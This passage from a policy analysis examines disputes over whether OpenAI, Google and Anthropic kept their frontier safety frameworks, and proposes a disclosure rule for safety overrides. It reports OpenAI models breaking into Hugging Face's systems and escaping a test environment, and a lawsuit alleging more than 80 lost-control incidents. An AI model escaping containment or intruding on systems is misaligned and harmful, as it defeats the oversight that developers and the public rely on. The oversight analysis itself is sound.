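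Five days after the release, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking its framework and therefore the law. The group argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release, and that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy when an earlier, weaker model had already led benchmarks for autonomous work. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, wrote that the rule "doesn't look ambiguous to me".

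OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. A spokesperson said the model had completed the full testing and governance process, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed that the model did not show long-range autonomy. If so, nobody overrode the advisers, and the dispute is over whether OpenAI and its advisers excused the model from a safeguard that the framework required.

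OpenAI's system card contains some evidence for the critics' doubts about autonomy. Testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. This makes a confident finding that the model lacks autonomy harder to defend, although it does not show that the model can carry out an attack without direction.

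The argument resumed in July, after two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems. In Nolan's 2026 article on the break-in, Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said that the models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked, "where are the safeguards now". The break-in involved later and more capable models than the February dispute, so it cannot settle that dispute. But the models escaped a test environment inside OpenAI, which is an example of the danger the disputed safeguards were meant to address.

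OpenAI says it approved the release of GPT-5.3-Codex under its framework. The framework's wording better supports the critics, so the release looks more like a waiver that OpenAI described as an interpretation. In 2002 the bar association's committee asked the SEC not to count it as a waiver when a company interprets its code and concludes that nobody violated it, which is the kind of conclusion OpenAI reached here.

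The timing has two possible explanations. OpenAI noticed the ambiguity when the stricter reading would first have worked against its interests, which looks convenient. But GPT-5.3-Codex was also the first model the rule applied to, and people often discover that a rule is unclear when they first have to use it.

OpenAI disclosed more than a company must disclose when it interprets its own ethics code. It published its reading on the day of the release and admitted the limits of its monitoring. However, this information was deep in a long document, on page 29 according to Gallagher. The introduction described the High classification as "activating the associated safeguards", so a reader who stopped there would not have known about the exception.

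### Google's reliance on earlier tests

On February 12, 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of symbolic reasoning on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Gallagher quotes Google's Frontier Safety Framework as requiring evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

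The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson said the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro. When the group asked again, Google added that "additional safety evaluations" had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card.

The Midas Project infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. If so, people used an unannounced model for seven days while Google pointed to tests of the previous model. The inference is plausible, but it rests on the timing and the size of the improvement, and a model can also score higher by spending longer on each problem. The comparison with Gemini 3 Pro may also exaggerate what the update changed, because Gallagher does not give the previous Deep Think's score.

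Even if Google was right about the underlying model, its first answer did not resolve the question, because the rule Gallagher quotes depends on how much performance improved, regardless of which model produced the improvement. In the warehouse example, the equivalent would be the finance chief adding a second storey and the company relying on last year's appraisal because it was still the same building.

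The release would be an approval if the additional evaluations Google cited in its second answer covered the dangers in its framework and took place before the launch. If Google launched the update without the required tests, and its managers knew this, the release would be an ignored breach. Gallagher does not report the dates or results of the evaluations. An approval is the closest match because no evidence contradicts Google's statement, but outsiders cannot check it.

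Google's description of the model could also have legal consequences. SB 53 requires companies to report on new frontier models, so a company that treats a release as a new mode of an old model may conclude that it does not have to report.

### Anthropic's decision to drop the pause

Anthropic used to promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy that if a model reached a certain capability, the company would put specified safeguards in place or pause development. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause when the company could not meet the required safety standard.

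This was an amendment, and Anthropic presented it as one. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, explained the reasons for it. Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist, told *TIME* that Anthropic could not make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead".

This case is only weakly comparable to evasion of the ethics-code rules. A company that amends its ethics code has to give only the date and a brief description of the change, but Anthropic also gave its reasons. Gallagher also does not name a model that Anthropic could release only because of the change. In the warehouse example, by contrast, the board removed the appraisal rule on Monday so it could approve a particular sale on Tuesday.

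Gallagher objects mainly to the substance of the change, arguing that the policy had been the strongest safety commitment any frontier company had made and that Anthropic abandoned its central promise when keeping it looked expensive. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They reasoned that developers depend on investors and suppliers of computing power, who will not tolerate safety commitments that reduce their returns. On this view, even a company that sincerely cares about safety has to behave like its competitors or lose the money it needs to stay at the frontier.

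Disclosure does not answer this objection. Anthropic's openness let people see that it was promising less, but it did not replace the promise.

### Karnofsky's argument

According to Karnofsky, the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If the company found that a model had crossed certain thresholds, it might have to slow down at great commercial cost while its competitors kept building. The people who judged borderline test results therefore had a strong reason to conclude that the model was not dangerous. Without an automatic pause, the company loses less by acknowledging that a model has crossed a threshold.

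This reasoning resembles Manne's theory that a costly disclosure rule pushes companies towards substitutes. In Karnofsky's account, the substitute for an expensive pause is a finding that no pause is needed.

Whether the change makes people safer depends on how strong the pressure is. If a company has built a dangerous model, the chance that it pauses is the chance that it acknowledges the danger multiplied by the chance that it then pauses. The figures below are invented.

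| Policy | Chance of acknowledging the danger | Chance of pausing if it does | Overall chance of a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding pause, moderate pressure | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| Binding pause, severe pressure | 10% | 90% | 9% |
| No binding pause | 90% | 20% | 18% |

Dropping the pause doubles the chance that the company stops if the pressure is severe, but cuts that chance to a third if the pressure is moderate. In both cases the company acknowledges the danger more often, which has some value of its own because governments and other companies can prepare and the company itself can add safeguards short of a pause.

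Karnofsky's testimony suggests the pressure was moderate, since he does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable judgments under the old policy. The pressure might have grown as models approached the most demanding thresholds, so his argument works better as a forecast than as an account of something that had already gone wrong.

OpenAI's conduct only partly supports the forecast. In February, OpenAI interpreted its framework as requiring an expensive safeguard only if GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, and found that it did not. This finding fits Karnofsky's argument, though it may have been correct. Yet OpenAI later acknowledged that Astra had reached the Critical level, even though its framework tied that level to a halt in development. By then its models had already broken into another company, so a denial would have been hard to believe.

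Anthropic could also have remedied the problem while keeping the pause, by letting outside experts decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. Similarly, if a finance chief pressures the appraisers of her warehouse, the board should hire appraisers she cannot influence before it considers abolishing appraisals.

Independent experts would not solve the problem Kaplan raised, however. A company that pauses alone loses ground to its competitors even if it measures its models honestly, and the world may be no safer if less careful companies take the lead. This argument is separate from Karnofsky's and would justify dropping the pause even if nobody had ever felt pressure to misjudge a test.

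Critics are right that Anthropic diluted its promises, since version 3.0 removed its firmest constraint. It is less clear that the change made safety worse. Version 3.0 requires approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is a real check, though both bodies can grant it. Karnofsky gives a good reason to take the judgment away from people under commercial pressure, but the case for removing the consequence depends more on Kaplan's point about competition.

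### Two frameworks at one company

Just before SB 53 took effect, and before it dropped the pause, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy because it defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, and in Gallagher's view it then treated the law "as an exercise in minimizing its commitments".

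Under the arrangement, Anthropic's promise to pause was voluntary when the company removed it, so SB 53's duty to justify material changes probably did not apply. Anthropic's explanation seems to have been voluntary too.

OpenAI's position changed in a similar way. In February the Midas Project treated the Preparedness Framework as legally binding. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May, and in July Nolan described the Preparedness Framework as a voluntary commitment.

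The new document soon led to its own dispute. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the document commits OpenAI to giving each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and Astra contained no tiers. The Midas Project counted at least three violations of SB 53.

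OpenAI again said it was confident that it had complied. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework instead. But according to the Midas Project, that framework includes no assessment of loss of control, so assessments under it could not replace the missing tier.

OpenAI may have assigned the tiers and kept them private, or it may never have assigned them. If it never did, this was closer to an ignored breach than anything that happened with GPT-5.3-Codex, because the promise was specific and OpenAI has not called it ambiguous. A company with two frameworks can answer a question about one by describing its work under the other, so outsiders have more trouble establishing what happened.

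Some public companies also split their ethics rules across documents, with a separate code for senior financial officers. The SEC kept its waiver rule narrow so that companies would not cut back their broader codes.

That reasoning is the best defence of a second framework. If a state could penalise a developer for missing any promise in its most ambitious policy, the company's lawyers would advise it to promise less. A legal document with few commitments lets the company experiment with stricter rules elsewhere and change them as the technology changes. The policy analyst Dean Ball similarly argues that SB 53's lack of detailed standards is a strength, because AI is developing too fast for legislators to define the right ones.

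The drawback is that the public may judge the company by the stricter document while the state can enforce only the less demanding one. Independent audits would not help much either. Gallagher expects that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its Frontier Compliance Framework, because the framework is easy to satisfy.

### California's response

No regulator seems to have penalised a company over any of the four original cases. In February the California attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation of OpenAI. The office had written to xAI in January, but that letter concerned sexual images made with Grok (*Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026).

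The break-in at Hugging Face drew a stronger response. The attorney general opened a formal investigation in August. That month OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The attorney general subpoenaed the company in late September, and the state sued in November.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control, but "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also accuses the company of obstructing the investigation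 by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The state has yet to prove these allegations.

The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. In both this case and the SEC's United Airlines case, the authorities acted after a visible scandal and relied on broader laws than the one written for disclosure.

If California wins on this theory, the distinction between a company's two frameworks may matter less. A developer that publicly promises careful testing but secretly breaks its own policies could be liable for misleading the public, even if those policies appear only in a voluntary document. The theory would not apply to a company that, like Anthropic, openly withdraws a promise before acting differently.

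## What a disclosure rule for safety overrides would have to specify

None of the three disputed releases came with a notice that named the rule the company had set aside and the person who had allowed it. A law could require such notices, but one that copied section 406 would probably produce very few, because AI developers could use the same gaps as other companies.

### The event that requires a notice

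Section 406 depends on the word "waiver", and each company decides whether it has granted one. Rodrigues and Stegemoller would avoid this problem by requiring notice of top officers' deals even if the company's code allows them, and Mori would require notice of every approval of a senior officer's conflict. The equivalent rule for AI would require notice whenever a developer releases a model, uses it internally or continues a training run while a safeguard listed in its framework is missing. An investigator could confirm any of these events from the company's logs.

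Some frameworks already make this possible by pairing dangers with safeguards. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, describe a rule that if a measure of risk reaches one threshold, a measure of the safeguards must reach another. For example, under the August version of METR's template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), if a model can carry out damaging cyberattacks by itself, the developer must check customers' identities before giving them access to the model's advanced hacking abilities. Whether those checks were running on the day of release is a question of fact.

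Under this trigger, OpenAI would have had to file a notice for GPT-5.3-Codex, because its monitoring fell short of the safeguards listed in its framework. OpenAI could have cited its reading of the framework as the reason for going ahead, but it would still have had to file.

The trigger would also cover breaches that nobody approved. The SEC's rule on implicit waivers counts time only from when an executive officer knows of the breach. An AI rule could count from when anyone responsible for safety learns of it, including an engineer who finds unauthorised early access in a log.

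If a company must give notice only when it overrides a safeguard listed in its safety framework, the rule fails when the framework lists none. Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve frameworks and found that most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps, including pausing development. The law would therefore need to list a few events that always require a notice, such as releasing a model against the written advice of the company's safety body or before the company finishes its planned tests.

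Securities law already requires some companies to disclose a safety event. Under the SEC's *Form 8-K*, a mining company must report any imminent danger order it receives under federal mine safety law, with the date and the mine's name and location. The company cannot avoid reporting by relabeling the danger, because an outside inspector issues the order. American AI developers have no comparable inspectors, so a disclosure rule for safety overrides would have to rely on the developers' own records.

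### Who decides and who can object

The SEC did not specify who may grant a waiver, and AI frameworks often have the same gap. Stelling and colleagues found it unclear who made the final decision or could veto it, and they gave seven of the twelve frameworks a zero on internal audit. An override rule could require a named executive to make the decision and a board committee to confirm or reverse it within days.

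A vote alone would not be enough. Enron's directors voted on Fastow's waivers without ever hearing the treasurer's complaint. Form 8-K deals with this problem in two other situations by putting a dissenting account on the public record:

- If an auditor tells a company that investors should no longer rely on its published accounts, the company must ask the auditor for a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's disclosure. The company must file the letter within two business days of receiving it.
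- If a director resigns over a disagreement about the company's operations or policies, the company must describe the disagreement and file any letter the director wrote about it. This would already apply if a director of a listed AI company resigned over a release.

An AI rule could similarly let safety advisers attach a statement to an override notice. Advisers appointed by the chief executive might hesitate to do so, but those who wrote one could make sure the company described their objection accurately.

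### When the notice is due and what it contains

Four business days is a quick deadline for disclosing a warehouse sale but a slow one for a model that thousands of people can use within minutes. A company planning a release should know beforehand which safeguards are missing, so it could publish the notice the same day. The four-day limit could remain for training runs and internal use, where the company may discover the problem later. For missing facts, the rule could follow the cybersecurity item on Form 8-K, under which a company files on time, states what it does not yet know, and adds the information within four business days of getting it.

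An override notice should go further than the brief notice that Item 5.05 requires. It should quote the rule being overridden, state which safeguard was missing and why the company went ahead, and describe any substitute safeguards. It should also give an expiry date, by which the company has to restore the safeguard, stop the activity or publish a new notice explaining the extension. At Enron, nothing forced the directors to reconsider Fastow's waivers when their quarterly reviews stopped.

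The rule should also require a new notice when a company abandons a substitute safeguard. This would close the gap that section 406 leaves for conditions attached to a waiver.

### One register for overrides and amendments

Waivers posted on company websites are impossible to count, and Rodrigues and Stegemoller concluded that website disclosure was inadequate for securities regulation. AI developers could instead file their disclosures in one permanent public register, with separate categories for overrides and amendments.

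The rule could also require companies to file a statement every quarter, even if they had nothing to report. Silence is hard to challenge in court, but "we overrode no safeguards this quarter" is a specific claim that an investigator can prove false.

If overrides attracted more attention than amendments, developers would have a reason to amend their safety rules instead of overriding them. When a company amends its ethics code, Form 8-K requires only a brief description of the change. It requires more for bylaws, the company's rules for running itself. A company that changes its bylaws without first announcing the proposal to shareholders must describe the new provision and any old provision it replaced.

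Stelling and colleagues found that some AI companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification, and that without a change log, outsiders could not easily tell this from legitimate adaptation. METR added a change log section to its template in November 2025. An AI rule could go further by requiring developers to publish the old and new wording side by side before relying on the change, and to name any model the change allows them to release.

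The table separates existing rules and published proposals from what is only an inference from the ethics-code record.

| Part of the rule | Existing rule or published proposal | Inference for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Rodrigues and Stegemoller would disclose top officers' deals under any code | Disclose releases, internal use and training runs without a listed safeguard |
| Decision | The exchanges require a board or committee vote on top officers' waivers | Name the executive who decided and let safety advisers respond |
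| Deadline | Four business days for ethics waivers | Same day for a public release |
| Contents | Nasdaq requires the reasons for a waiver | Add substitute safeguards and an expiry date |
| Register | The SEC keeps Form 8-K filings in a public database | Require a quarterly statement even when there is nothing to report |
| Amendments | Form 8-K requires the old and new provisions for some bylaw changes | Publish the change before relying on it |

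### An invented notice

In the earlier example, an AI developer's framework requires four weeks of outside testing, and its chief executive orders the release after two. A notice with only the contents that Item 5.05 requires might read:

> On March 1, 2027, Northfield AI waived the testing requirement in its safety framework for Maria Olsen, its chief executive.

A notice under the rule described here might read:

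> Northfield AI released its N4 model on March 1, 2027. Our safety framework requires four weeks of outside testing and the safety committee's approval before we release a model that can break into well-defended networks. The outside team had completed two weeks, and the committee had voted 4 to 1 against release. Maria Olsen, our chief executive, ordered the release because a competitor launched a similar model on February 25. The board's risk committee will confirm or reverse her decision by March 5. Until the testing ends, only 200 customers whose identities we have checked can use the model's network tools. This override expires on March 19. If the safety committee has not approved the model by then, we will withdraw it. We have given the state the test results so far. We are not publishing them because they describe weaknesses we have not yet fixed. We attach the safety committee's statement.

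The short notice omits the committee's objection and contains little that anyone could prove false. A regulator could check the longer notice against the outside team's records and the customer list, and anyone could see on March 20 whether the model was still available. Readers could also judge the reason for skipping the tests. Matching a competitor is a weaker reason than fixing a dangerous flaw in the previous model.

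### Objections

Manne's theory predicts that developers would respond to such a rule by promising less. The list of events that always require a notice would limit this, because a company would have to report those events even if it deleted the related safeguard from its framework. Lawmakers could also require promises that some developers already make. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks and found a median of 18%, but a company that adopted the best practices from all twelve would score 54%.

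These measures would not remove the incentive entirely, but the evidence that section 406 itself weakened ethics codes is incomplete, as Manne acknowledged on Truth on the Market. Some AI companies have also weakened their frameworks without any duty to disclose overrides, so keeping overrides private does not protect strict frameworks either.

Breaking a safety framework violates SB 53, so a developer that disclosed an override could be admitting to a violation. Section 406 does not have this problem. California could impose a much smaller penalty for an override that the developer promptly disclosed than for one it hid. It would still need some penalty, or developers could ignore their frameworks whenever they were willing to publish a notice.

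A notice could also help attackers by revealing that a model has a dangerous ability or lacks a particular defence. The SEC faced a similar problem when it required companies to disclose cybersecurity incidents. Its rule lets a company leave out technical details that would impede its response, and the US Attorney General can delay the disclosure for up to 30 days if it would seriously threaten national security or public safety. The Attorney General can extend the delay by another 30 days and, in extraordinary national security cases, by 60 more. After that, the SEC can consider requests for more time.

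This system is useful because the government, not the company, decides on the delay. An AI developer could send the full notice to a regulator at once and publish a version without the sensitive details. If revealing even the existence of the override would be dangerous, the regulator could hold back the public notice for a fixed period. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes a similar division for outside audits of AI developers, with redacted reports for the public and full ones for boards and, in some cases, regulators.

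In an emergency, a company may have to act before it can write a full explanation. If criminals are exploiting a flaw in a widely used model, releasing a corrected version after one day of testing may be safer than waiting four weeks. A disclosure rule allows the early release because it does not require advance permission. The company could send the regulator a few lines within 24 hours and complete the notice later. Emergency overrides should expire quickly, since a company can create its own urgency. Enron's directors approved the LJM1 partnership by telephone two days before the end of the quarter.

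Finally, people may ignore the notices, as investors seem largely to have ignored ethics waivers. An override notice can still be useful if only a few readers, such as regulators, large customers and watchdog groups, pay attention to it. Having to disclose an override may also affect the decision before anyone reads the notice. According to Rodrigues, section 406 works best when the duty to disclose makes a company examine why an insider wants a waiver, and then avoid the conflict or make the deal as fair as possible. Nobody has shown how often this happens, so a regulator should have a duty to review each override notice and the power to demand more information.

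### Where the analogy breaks

Disclosures under Section 406 go to investors, who can sell their shares, vote against directors or sue. Most of the people an unsafe model might harm have no such power over its developer, and the developer's shareholders may profit from the override. A disclosure rule for safety overrides would therefore have to require developers to notify an authority that can stop the release, as well as publish a notice.

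Stelling and colleagues point out that some AI disasters could also be irreversible or global, leaving no chance to learn from them. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not copies that people have downloaded. The legal claim after the event, which Langevoort considered the main benefit of such disclosure rules, is much less useful when the damage is permanent. For the most dangerous models, lawmakers would have a stronger case for requiring outside approval before a release than for requiring notice of it.

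Finally, Rodrigues and Stegemoller could check waivers against proxy statements, but AI developers do not have to publish a comparable list of releases and training runs that shows which safeguards were in place.

### Finding a second record

The simplest substitute would be a checklist for every release, showing each safeguard and test the developer's framework required and whether it was completed. An unfinished item without an override notice would suggest a violation, much as an insider deal without a waiver did. This is an inference from the method in *Placebo Ethics*. A company could falsify the checklist, so someone would have to check it against the company's internal records.

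Brundage and colleagues propose auditors who could do this. They would check a company's practices against its own safety policies, including at models it uses only internally, and review major releases and serious incidents as they occurred. The proposal has four levels of assurance:

- At level 1, auditors spend weeks or a few months on one system, with limited access to internal information.
- At level 2, they spend at least several months at the company. They read release checklists, decision records and logs of concerns that staff have raised, and interview staff about how the company makes decisions in practice.
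- At level 3, they work at the company for years and can examine any area of concern.
- At level 4, they continuously check for attempts to deceive them.

A level 2 auditor could find a safety committee's objection in the decision records and look for the matching override notice. A level 1 auditor might examine the company's best-controlled model instead and miss the objection. Even a level 2 audit is better at finding mistakes than at finding deliberate deception, and levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible when Brundage and colleagues published the proposal in January 2026. They recommended level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

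If the public saw only redacted audit reports, it could not compare them with the register. Each report could therefore state how many overrides the auditors had found and how many the company had disclosed. Brundage and colleagues do not include these counts in their summary of what audit reports should contain, but the counts would let outsiders check the reports against the register without exposing technical secrets.

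Auditors can also fail, as Arthur Andersen's partners apparently did when they kept their concerns about Fastow's funds from Enron's Audit Committee. Brundage and colleagues recommend safeguards for auditors' independence and an oversight body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created that board in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act to inspect and discipline the firms that audit public companies. Rodrigues thought it unclear in 2009 whether the board would enforce ethics rules better than earlier bodies had. She also wrote that companies tend to adopt controls that auditors can measure over controls that work. An AI developer might likewise replace a difficult safety judgment with a test that is easy to pass.

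Incident reports would be a weaker second record because they cover only overrides that lead to incidents. They could still help if whoever submits one had to state whether any required safeguard was missing at the time and whether the company had filed an override notice.

Employees may know about overrides that cause no visible harm. If SB 53 also required override notices, the safety staff it protects could report a missing notice without having to show that the release itself was dangerous. Rodrigues cites studies in which many callers to corporate hotlines wanted advice on what was appropriate, so staff could also use a hotline to ask whether a planned release needed a notice. But employees' reports are too irregular to show how many overrides a company has hidden.

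Any of these sources would make concealment riskier. Suppose publicity about an override costs a company $5 million, whether the company discloses it or someone else reveals it, and the penalty is $100,000 for a disclosed override and $1 million for a hidden one. Disclosure then costs $5.1 million, while concealment costs $6 million multiplied by the chance of discovery, so disclosure is cheaper only if that chance is above 85%. If the chance is 20%, the penalty for concealment would have to exceed $20.5 million, but if audits raised it to 60%, a penalty above $3.5 million would be enough. These figures are invented, and a company caught hiding an override would probably suffer worse publicity than one that disclosed it. Still, California's present maximum of $1 million per violation would probably be too low unless hidden overrides were very likely to be discovered.
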